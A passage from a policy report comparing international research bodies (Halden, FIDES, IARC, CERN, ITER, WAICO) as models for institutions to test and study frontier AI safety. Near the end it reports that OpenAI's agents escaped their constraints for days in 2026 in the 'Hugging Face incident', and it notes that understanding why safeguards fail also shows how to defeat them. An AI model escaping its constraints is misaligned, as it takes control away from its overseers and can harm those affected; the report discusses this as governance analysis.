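Membership in the project did not guarantee access to the reactor. A nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Norway expired in 2014, which restricted American use of Halden until a new agreement took effect, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Legislation to restore nuclear cooperation agreement with Norway*.

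One of the reactor's safety valves had failed, and its operating licence was due to expire in 2020. In June 2018, after assessing the financial and operational risks, IFE's board decided not to restart the reactor or apply for a longer licence. Organisations in 19 countries were taking part at the time, but IFE owned the reactor, so they had no obvious way to keep it open.

The work that did not need a reactor continued. The human-factors research became a separate project in 2021, with Norway contributing 21 million kroner a year for the first three years, according to IFE's *The Halden Project continues*. The fuel project has spent its last years organising its data and ends this month. Its budget for 2024–2026 was about €3.9 million, too little to run a reactor.

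### A replacement across several laboratories

In January 2018, five months before the closure, the NEA held a workshop on the shortage of fuel-testing facilities. After more meetings, it launched the Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES) in 2021. FIDES pays for experiments at laboratories in several countries and has no reactor of its own.

Members pay a fee roughly the size of their Halden contributions into a common fund. Members that want a particular experiment form a core group and propose it to a governing board. If the board approves, the fund covers part of the cost and the core group pays a substantial share. In return, the core group has the exclusive right to guide the experiment, according to NEA (2019). NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* allows the core group's members to contribute work or equipment instead of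 money.

This means nobody has to pay most of the cost of an experiment that interests only two or three members. It also gives the richest members the most influence over what the laboratories study. In April 2026, the programme had participants from 14 countries and the European Commission (NEA, 2026). Losing one laboratory would now hurt the programme much less than losing Halden did.

### The cancer agency inside the WHO

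The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) began as a French initiative in November 1963. The WHO's constitution already allowed its assembly of member states to set up research institutions, and in May 1965 the assembly created IARC by a one-page resolution with a statute attached.

The statute was to take effect once five of the states behind the plan had accepted it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Agency for Research on Cancer*, France accepted on 1 June, West Germany and the United States on 11 June, Britain in July, and Italy, the fifth, on 15 September. The Soviet Union had accepted in August, so both Cold War powers were members within days of the statute taking effect. The governing council first met on 23 September.

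IARC's *Statute, Rules and Regulations* (2014) gives that council most of the powers of an independent organisation's board. Each participating state has one vote, and so does the head of the WHO. The council chooses IARC's director, approves its programme and adopts its budget, which requires a two-thirds majority of the participating states. A separate council of scientists, who do not represent their governments, reviews the research and recommends projects. IARC keeps its money apart from the WHO's. The WHO's assembly still has to accept any change to the statute, but IARC's accountants do not consider the agency to be under the WHO's control.

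A WHO member can join IARC if two-thirds of the participating states believe it can contribute to the scientific work. This is a useful test for a research body, and no single member can block a candidate, unlike in GPAI, where any member can. IARC now has 30 participating states, including the United States, China and Russia.

IARC spent €51.9 million in 2025, about seven times as much as the climate panel, according to its *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026). Slightly over half went on staff. The agency employs epidemiologists, statisticians and laboratory scientists in a building in Lyon that France provided, and it funds collaborative research elsewhere. One of its research branches studies the biological mechanisms by which cancers develop.

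About half of IARC's income comes from assessed contributions and half from voluntary ones, including research grants. Participating states share 70 per cent of the assessed budget equally and the rest according to their means. The smallest contribution for 2026 is about €621,000, 31 times GPAI's fee. The United States, China and Japan owe the most, about €1.68 million each, according to IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* (2026). Each of the three owes only 6.6 per cent of the assessed total, so the agency could survive losing any one of them.

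Even assessed contributions can go unpaid. Participating states were €10.2 million behind at the end of 2025, and Iran gave notice that it would leave in August 2026 with €5.4 million unpaid. A working group proposed that the agency leave long-term debtors' dues out of its spending plans until the money arrives, which seems overdue.

### The dispute over glyphosate

Besides its laboratory research, IARC publishes the Monographs, in which invited experts classify substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In March 2015 a group of 17 experts from 11 countries classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals. That November, however, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk.

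Monsanto had a lot of money at stake, since European regulators were reviewing glyphosate's licence and hundreds of American cancer patients were suing. Le Monde reported that the company's lawyers wrote to the non-American members of the group demanding their drafts, comments and data tables. In 2017 the US House science committee sent IARC critical letters. The next year the House Appropriations Committee moved to withhold the American contribution of about $2 million, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018).

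The most substantial criticism concerned a large American study of farm workers and their families. The experts did not consider the study's unpublished data, which showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. Aaron Blair, who chaired the expert group, was also the study's lead investigator. The American Chemistry Council and Monsanto suggested that IARC withdraw the classification, according to Chemistry World.

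IARC (2018) replied that its experts use only public studies, so that others can check their reasoning. They had considered the farm study's published results, which also showed no link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but gave more weight to other studies that found one. Blair testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers had shown him had changed his opinion. This is a reasonable defence, though it comes from one side of the dispute. The rule prevents a company from relying on favourable studies that nobody else can examine, but here it also excluded relevant data that the chair knew about.

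IARC was able to keep the classification partly because outside experts write and agree the text, and the statute gives governments no vote on it. In 2017 the governing council supported the director's efforts to coordinate better with the WHO, which separately assesses how much risk a substance poses in practice. This was a fairly mild response to two years of attacks, and it did not change the experts' conclusion.

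The pressure on IARC's funding has continued. In its report for 2025, the agency listed as a severe risk that lobbying might lead donors to cut funding for the Monographs. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health is cutting ties with IARC after the American withdrawal from the WHO. In June 2026, the US health department's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans* accused IARC of "advancing politicized narratives". The pesticide industry's American trade group welcomed the statement three days later.

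Even so, the United States has not left IARC. Twelve days before that statement, its delegate at the council's meeting in Lyon argued against delaying a revision of the scale of contributions, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026). The statute opens IARC to members of the WHO, so the American position is legally a little odd, but it shows that a government can reject a parent organisation and still take part in its research body. That is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to involve Washington in a research body linked to the UN, although the United States owed IARC €4.5 million in February.

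### How long each arrangement took

| Arrangement | Main legal steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Halden | Council decision creating a nuclear agency, then an agreement among seven countries | Under four months from "no decisions" to signature |
| IARC | Assembly resolution with a statute, then acceptance by five founding states | About 22 months from the French initiative to entry into force |
| FIDES | Agreement among participants under the existing NEA | About three years from the first workshop to launch |

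FIDES took the longest although it needed the least new law. The NEA had to bring together regulators, research institutes and companies from many countries, none of which offered most of the facilities. A government that offers a working laboratory may therefore save more time than a clever legal design would.

### An illustration: an AI testing programme under the OECD

The programme described here, which no government has proposed, illustrates how the OECD could host frontier AI testing by copying Halden and FIDES.

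The OECD's Council would create the programme by a decision, much as its predecessor created the nuclear agency. The programme would have its own board and budget, and OECD members could choose whether to join. Those that stayed out would not pay or vote, so they would have less reason to object. GPAI's members would receive the published results but would not approve each test.

National AI safety institutes would do the work, and one of them would be the main host. Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate because it has engineers and access to models. The staff would stay on AISI's payroll, so the programme would not have to fit them into the OECD's salary grades. If a test harmed an outside company, the British government would still be answerable. A second institute, perhaps Singapore's or Korea's, should be able to run the same tests in case Britain lost interest.

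Suppose ten other governments each paid €620,000 a year, about the smallest contribution to IARC, and Britain, as host, paid 35 per cent of the total, as Norway did. The budget would be about €9.5 million a year, of which Britain would pay €3.3 million. That budget is more than the minimum Brookings suggested for a new AI body but well below AISI's funding. It would pay for a good testing team but not a programme of pretraining experiments.

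The parties would sign for three years at a time and could include institutes, regulators and developers, as at Halden. Members interested in a test would form a core group, pay most of the test's cost and see the full record. Other members would receive a summary without the details that could help an attacker. For instance, if Japan and Korea wanted to know how well agents could attack industrial control systems, they could pay AISI to build the test without showing the attack methods to every member.

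The programme would need a different approval process from FIDES. A board that considers each experiment separately would be too slow when a developer offers a model for four days, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The board could approve types of test in advance and let the host decide when to run them.

Like IARC, it should also keep governments from deciding the findings. The board would control the budget, and an independent scientific group would decide what the results meant and what to publish. Developers should have less influence than the companies at Halden. Monsanto had an observer at the glyphosate meeting who could follow the discussion but had no part in the decision, and the same rule would suit a developer whose model was being tested.

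### What the programme would still lack

The programme would give developers little reason to take part. Companies came to Halden because it had a rare facility, which an American industry representative called "a critical asset for U.S. companies" that helped them compete. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more computing power than any host could offer, and they can already work with AISI directly. The programme could attract them if several governments accepted one set of results in place of their own tests, so that developers didn't have to repeat similar work in each country. Regulators would have to agree to that separately.

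Under an optional agreement, the OECD also could not compel a developer to hand over a model or the records of an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

National law could also interrupt access, as it did for American users of Halden after 2014. For instance, the US government could forbid a company from sending an unreleased model to a foreign institute. The members would probably need an understanding with the US government before they spent much money.

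IARC's best defence against Monsanto was that its experts could point to studies anyone could read. AI testers could rely on this defence only partly, because a tester who reports that a model can break into company networks may have to withhold the evidence, and a developer's lawyers could exploit that. Having a second institute repeat the most important tests would help, as would a legal rule protecting the testers' drafts and internal messages.

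A Chinese institute could in principle sign the agreement, as the Shanghai engineers did for the human-factors project. American officials might accept this for tests on models that anyone can download, but much less likely for tests on unreleased American models. Politics has also affected membership at Halden, where Russia is listed as suspended from the fuel project.

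## Proposals for a new institution

A testing programme inside the OECD would rely on national institutes for engineers and access to models. Some researchers propose a joint laboratory with its own staff, computers and agreements with developers. No group of governments has built one. China launched a new intergovernmental organisation for AI in July 2026, but safety research is not its main purpose.

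### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues outlined such a laboratory, the AI Safety Project, in 2023. It would recruit leading experts in AI and other fields, give them a great deal of computing power and engineering help, and obtain models through agreements with the main developers. The staff would measure dangerous capabilities, look for training methods that reduce them, and work out how to deploy systems securely and respond to accidents.

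Ho and colleagues modelled the AI Safety Project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Governments own both, but Ho and colleagues thought the project could do without government ownership because so much of the expertise is in companies and non-profit groups. A private foundation would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, but it would have no assessed contributions from member states.

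They offered two main reasons for pooling the work. Safety research is a public good, so a company or government that pays for a better safeguard gets only part of the benefit and is likely to spend too little. A prestigious international project might also attract people who would otherwise never work on AI safety. This matters because a laboratory that only hired people away from OpenAI and Anthropic would add little to the world's supply of safety researchers.

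The project would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give governments a reason to join. The two categories would overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety finding that a developer could also sell.

Ho and colleagues gave no budget, staff size or site. They described the project alongside three other institutions:

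| Institution | Main work | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | The climate panel | Politics, and too little research to assess |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Civil aviation and nuclear agencies | Slow procedures, and states' reasons to join |
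| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research | CERN and ITER | Model access, and drawing talent from developers |

The UN panel now does much of what "International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposed for its commission. The paper treats the commission and the AI Safety Project as an obvious pair, since a commission could add its own research, or a laboratory could start publishing assessments. The UN panel cannot add research under its present mandate.

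Checking compliance is a different job from research. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons, and an AI inspectorate might visit large data centres to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model. Inspectors need agreed rules and a right of entry, and must assume that somebody may be hiding something, whereas researchers mostly need willing partners. A developer would be much less willing to lend a model for an experiment if the same organisation could use the results to prove a violation.

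### Laboratories that would build their own models

People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used it in February 2025 when announcing €20 billion for large shared computing centres, mainly to help European companies and scientists compete. Plans that put safety first are more drastic, and most would restrict what companies may build.

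Scholefield and colleagues reviewed three of these proposals. Two set a limit on training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under those two, only the joint laboratory could develop a model above the limit.

- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over above 10²³ FLOP and would also study how to align AI with human intentions.
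- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in the version by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would take over above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give a joint laboratory any development whose risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, without fixing a number.

Bilge would bar everyone, including the joint laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also set an upper limit, which nobody could exceed until adequate safety measures existed.

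These limits are very low. The MAGIC limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and Bilge's is a hundredth. For years, companies have sold models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments would therefore have to take existing business away from some of the world's most valuable companies before either laboratory could work as proposed.

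The laboratory would have access to every frontier model because it would own them all. But the United States and China would both have to accept the treaty, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was secretly training a large model elsewhere. Meeting these conditions would solve most of the political problem and would be harder than founding the laboratory.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio proposed a looser arrangement, a network of non-profit laboratories that would develop defences against dangerous AI, independent of companies and under multilateral oversight. He preferred several laboratories so that one failure, or one group's abuse of power, would not ruin the whole effort. LawZero, the non-profit he now helps lead, resembles a single member of that network.

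One of the more detailed recent plans is *Building CERN for AI* (2025) by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European-led institution, open to partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The think tank estimated that this would cost roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. The plan aims to make Europe more competitive as well as to advance safety, and an institution with both aims would be tempted, as a company is, to release a model before its safety team had finished its work.

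At the Security Council in September, after the Hugging Face incident, company leaders asked for common standards and evaluation systems. They have not publicly asked for a joint laboratory.

### An illustration: the cost of a laboratory that borrows models

Most of the €30 billion would go on training and running new models. A laboratory like the AI Safety Project could cost far less, because it would study models built by others.

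If a new institution employed 200 researchers and engineers, and each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, their AI use would cost $528,000 a person, or about $106 million a year. If pay and overheads cost another $400,000 per employee, they would add $80 million, bringing the total to about $186 million a year (€161 million at $1.15 to the euro).

That is about three times what the WHO's cancer agency spends, and less than a sixtieth of the yearly cost of the Brussels plan. The estimate excludes pretraining experiments, which could easily double the cost. It also assumes that developers would charge list prices, although a developer that wanted the research might charge nothing, as OpenAI did for METR.

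A group of rich countries could afford this sum. When CERN began, Britain and France each paid just under 24 per cent of its budget. At that share, the two largest contributors to the AI laboratory would each pay about $44 million a year. The objections below are a bigger problem than funding for a laboratory that borrows frontier models, though funding is a serious difficulty for one that trains them.

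### Companies hold the models and the talent

A treaty can give a laboratory an unreleased model only if a government orders the developer to hand it over. Ho and colleagues hoped the project could negotiate access agreements and thought some research could use older models.

Their second reply has become much stronger since 2023, because AISI now estimates that some downloadable Chinese models are only about half a year behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. A joint laboratory could examine the weights of such models without anyone's permission, retrain them and publish the results, and the delay is acceptable for much original research.

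Downloadable models are not an acceptable substitute for access to a new model when testing it before release. They also would not have helped anyone investigate the Hugging Face incident, for which METR needed OpenAI's transcripts and staff. A new laboratory would have to obtain that kind of access as AISI does, and it would start without AISI's record of cooperation.

Besides dual appointments, Ho and colleagues suggested that the loss of talent from developers might shrink if safety practice became a settled profession, separate from research. Developers would then employ people to carry out established procedures, and others could improve those procedures elsewhere, much as airlines maintain aircraft without studying metal fatigue themselves. AI companies have not reached that stage, because their safety staff still have to invent new methods for each generation of models.

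A new institution would have a clear advantage over the UN in hiring, because its founders could set salaries from scratch and offer three-year contracts without fitting each post into an existing scale. It still could not match the shares that AI companies give their employees, so it would depend on people who value independence or the freedom to publish.

### Shared work could spread dangerous capabilities

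A researcher who learns why a safeguard fails also learns how to defeat it. If the laboratory had staff from twenty countries, each country's government might learn the method, and some could use it against the others.

Ho and colleagues proposed dividing up sensitive information, limiting how each person can use a model, and reviewing results internally before release. For example, one team could run attacks through a controlled interface without seeing the weights, which would be held by another team that didn't know which attacks had worked. These measures would reduce the danger, but they would leave fewer people able to find mistakes in an experiment. Ho and colleagues wanted enough scrutiny to keep the science sound, and an institution could learn only from experience how much secrecy that allows.

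CERN offers little guidance on handling results that are too dangerous to publish. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules made CERN easy for governments to trust and suited a science with few immediate uses. AI safety researchers could publish a better way of filtering training data on the same terms, but not a working method for getting bioweapon instructions out of a popular model.

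Much of the danger depends on the kind of laboratory governments choose. One that trained its own frontier models would create new models for spies to steal, and it might speed up the race by adding a competitor. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be riskier still, because it would aim to give more people access. Ho and colleagues suggested that it might exclude states likely to misuse the technology, or admit only states that had accepted common rules. A laboratory that borrowed models would add less risk, because the models would exist anyway, and it could refuse to hold the most sensitive ones.

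### Founding takes years

CERN is the usual example of success, and its founders set it up fairly quickly for a treaty organisation. In June 1950 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a proposal by the American physicist Isidor Rabi to help set up regional laboratories. The table applies CERN's pace to a hypothetical AI laboratory that gets a similar mandate in January 2027.

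| Step | CERN | Months from the start | AI laboratory at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO adopts the proposal | June 1950 | 0 | January 2027 |
| Governments agree on a provisional council | February 1952 | 20 | September 2028 |
| Twelve states sign the convention | July 1953 | 37 | February 2030 |
| The convention takes effect | September 1954 | 51 | April 2031 |
| The first accelerator runs | August 1957 | 86 | March 2034 |

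Nobody can now describe the systems that a laboratory opening in 2031 would study, given how far models advanced on AISI's cyber tests in 2026 alone.

The last step in the table would be much shorter for AI, because a laboratory can rent computers instead of building an accelerator. Some earlier steps could be shorter too. CERN's provisional council let physicists start designing machines more than two years before the convention took effect, and workers broke ground in May 1954, four months before it did. Governments could similarly give an AI laboratory a provisional budget and borrowed staff, and settle its permanent status while it worked.

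CERN's convention could take effect only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as host, and together those states had to account for at least three quarters of the budget. There was good reason to accept this delay, because it ensured that the money was secure. Early plans put the construction cost at about 120 million Swiss francs over seven years, which is very roughly CHF 80 million a year at today's prices. CERN now spends well over CHF 1 billion a year, so the founders of an AI laboratory should not treat their first budget as a ceiling.

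ITER shows how badly a larger project can go. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to President Reagan in November 1985, and seven members signed the agreement 21 years later. In between, the United States left and rejoined, and France and Japan competed for years to host the project. When they signed, the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operations to start in 2016. They now plan to begin research in 2034, and cost estimates exceed €20 billion.

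Part of the trouble came from how members contribute. Most supply components made at home, which supports their own industries but leaves engineers in France to fit together parts from many countries. An AI laboratory could avoid this by asking members for money and computing time. A fight over the site would be harder to avoid, since the host government could shut off the laboratory's power or claim jurisdiction over its models.

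The best answer to concerns about speed is to start with an existing national laboratory, as governments did at Halden. A joint laboratory built on AISI's staff and premises might open within a year. It would closely resemble the OECD programme, however, so its founders would have to justify the additional treaty. They could cite a longer guaranteed budget, and independence from the British government, which AISI lacks.

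### States may not join

Because governments see the risks of AI so differently, Ho and colleagues expected a few risk-conscious founders to lead, such as the American and British governments, AI developers and civil society groups. Other countries would join later. It now looks doubtful that the American government would help lead, given the administration's warnings against global governance.

Many other governments also put other goals ahead of safety. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. A laboratory that offered only safety research would therefore appeal to a minority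 of states, although it might attract more by training their scientists and giving them computing time.

CERN's history is encouraging because it began without either superpower. The United States supported the idea but was not a member, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Physicists from the two laboratories soon began exchanging visits. Despite its delays, ITER has kept the United States, China and Russia in one project through years of hostility.

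Neither ITER nor CERN is a close precedent for AI. Fusion power was decades from the market when ITER began, so the partners had little to lose by sharing the technology, whereas frontier AI is already a large export business and a military asset. CERN could do excellent physics with European money alone. Similarly, a group of middle-sized countries could do useful research on downloadable models, but they could not make an American or Chinese company give them access to any others.

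American companies could join a non-governmental laboratory even if the US government stayed out. But the government could still use export controls to stop them from sharing their best models, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's, so a laboratory without at least its tacit consent could lose access to those models at any time.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has shown that a new AI organisation can attract members quickly. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is therefore not part of the UN, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

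Representatives of five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members, with 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. By one Chinese estimate, the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The United States, Japan and the members of the European Union have not joined.

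WAICO had 38 founding members by November. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, making China the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and no second one seems to have followed by early December. WAICO has signatories and a headquarters city, but it does not yet exist in law.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analysed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO will have a decision-making Council of all members and a Secretariat in Shanghai. It will work only on civilian AI. Any state may apply, with no conditions on human rights or technical ability, but the Council must approve each application.

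The Council is to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of the members, so with 38 members, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 could pass a decision. Magliveras was more worried about the early period, because the organisation could start with three members and a quorum of two. If other signatories were slow to ratify, China and one other member could set its rules and budget.

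WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. It therefore has more possible sources of income than the UN panel, though it has not published a budget. It also does not appear to have named a head of its Secretariat.

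WAICO's purposes include having members address AI's risks together and promote safe and trustworthy systems. But its listed functions are mostly matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. The list provides for scientific cooperation but not for a laboratory. There is no public sign of a safety research programme, although the Council could set one up because the agreement lets it create subsidiary bodies.

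When China first proposed WAICO, a foreign ministry official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November, the ministry's spokesman was instead saying that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

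### Two readings of WAICO

Supporters regard WAICO as an answer to an unfair system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South and that Kazakhstan's president thought it could become a leading institution for AI. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said every nation needs a say.

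*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), also argues that AI is moving too fast for governance to wait. It adds that existing efforts are fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in them. The complaint about representation is fair, since GPAI has one African member and WAICO already has 13. The complaint about fragmentation is harder to accept because China added another organisation by founding WAICO.

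Critics see WAICO as a way for China to extend its influence. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called it part of a strategy of building parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He expected WAICO to make China's approach, which emphasizes state control of information, seem normal to officials who then promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thought that, on the evidence so far, WAICO grouped together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and that people were wrong to treat it mainly as a body for setting rules.

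Blablová's reading fits the known facts better. The most concrete promise from the Shanghai conference was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Such training is useful to a ministry in Lesotho or Laos but has little to do with frontier risk. Caster may still be right in the long run, because officials who train on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them and to copy the rules that come with them.

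Some members do not treat joining WAICO as a choice between two camps. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network.

As a home for frontier safety research, WAICO has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses from the AI Safety Project. China backs it and can give orders to several frontier developers, but nothing in the agreement obliges China to use that power, and American companies would be very unlikely to send an unreleased model to Shanghai. China is also pursuing cooperation on testing outside WAICO. Tanner and colleagues note that in July a Chinese government research academy used a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva to invite organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and resources.

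Blablová thinks WAICO could nevertheless make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing of models that are already public. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, and WAICO is meant to encourage open-source development, so its members will probably rely heavily on these models. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful behaviour than comparable Western ones.

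A modest programme would be enough to begin with. WAICO could pay universities in member countries to test downloadable models in local languages, and Kenya could contribute the methods it has used in the institutes' joint exercises. The results would be most useful if Chinese developers saw them before release, while they could still change the training data.

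## One central body or several venues

The UN, the OECD, the national institutes and the team behind the Safety Report each do part of the scientific work on frontier AI. Researchers were debating whether to concentrate such work before most of these efforts began. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of older institutions. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. The paper is about AI governance in general, so some of its arguments apply differently to research.

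### Political weight and efficiency

A central body usually has more influence over states and over rival organisations. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments took almost thirty years to correct this.

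In the Hugging Face incident, however, political weight did little to secure access to evidence. The UN panel reports to nearly every government but had to rely on published accounts, while METR read the transcripts because OpenAI gave it access. Compelling developers to share evidence requires jurisdiction over them, which a central body would have only if the American and Chinese governments delegated it. Cihon and colleagues make a similar point about the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which had American support from the start and may simply have been another form of American power.

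One argument for a central body is efficiency, since one secretariat costs less than several and a small foreign ministry can follow one process more easily than five. Environmental lawyers use the term "treaty congestion" for the burden of separate meetings and reporting duties under each agreement. Pooling research synthesis would bring only modest savings, because the UN panel and the Safety Report together list 35 people in support roles, some of whom have other jobs. Pooling would save more in testing, where building a range like Zero Energy takes months of specialists' time. A second institute that builds its own range provides a useful check on the first, but a tenth would add little.

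### Slowness and brittleness

Large institutions take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries agreed within eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues add that talks on a new technology go especially badly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments; frontier AI meets both conditions.

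A central institution can also break down or stall when circumstances change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change nearly stalled in autumn 2026, when a dispute about publication dates almost left it without permission to spend its own money. A central institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and its public failure could discredit better proposals that come later.

The WHO's cancer agency was also a single target for lobbyists, but its finding on glyphosate survived, partly because governments had no vote on it. This fits Cihon and colleagues' view that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation. They suggest expiry dates, periodic renegotiation and a structure that members can extend piece by piece. The UN panel will face something like a renegotiation in 2027, when its supporters can try to improve the mandate and its opponents can try to weaken it.

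### Membership, commitments and the choice of forum

Agreements rarely have both many members and demanding commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement expected opposition in the US Senate, so they kept legal obligations few enough that the president could join without a Senate vote. The United States joined but still withdrew later.

The UN's radiation committee made the same trade-off in 1955, attracting both Cold War powers by demanding little of them. Local fallout readings took the place of inspections. The trade-off is harsher for AI, because few outside measurements can replace a developer's records.

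When several bodies deal with one subject, states can also go forum shopping, moving to the body most likely to give them what they want or founding a new one. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker players sometimes manage it too. Campaigners against landmines, frustrated with slow talks in one forum, helped create the Ottawa Treaty in another.

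The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel but stayed in the AI institutes' network, where no vote can bind it. This selectivity deprives the UN of support but keeps American and British testers working together. If the network had been a UN programme, the Trump administration might well have left it, which would have harmed the science.

Cihon and colleagues cautiously concluded that a well-designed central body with a manageable subject could be better than fragmentation, but that governments could also lock themselves into a bad one, which would be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommended that someone monitor the existing bodies.

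### Why the UN's advisory body did not propose an agency

Secretary-General Guterres convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts, in October 2023 and asked it to consider, among other things, the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and help for poorer countries, but not a new agency.

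The experts gave two main reasons for not proposing an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. After consultations around the world, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one. Member states also had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The experts were candid about the UN's shortcomings and proposed only what it could realistically achieve within a year. They did well by that standard, since the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue eleven months later, though the dialogue meets once a year and they had wanted it to meet twice.

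They also named developments that might justify starting a formal process towards a stronger institution:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the release of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI is developing qualities that suggest "superintelligence"

The first condition is arguably met, because it requires only a prospect. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints for days, and the UN panel found no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The second condition is not met, at least in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. A downloaded model running on a rented server would be much harder to trace. The third condition is too vague to apply, and the word "superintelligence" has since become somewhat less useful as a warning. According to CBS News'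 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House now prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

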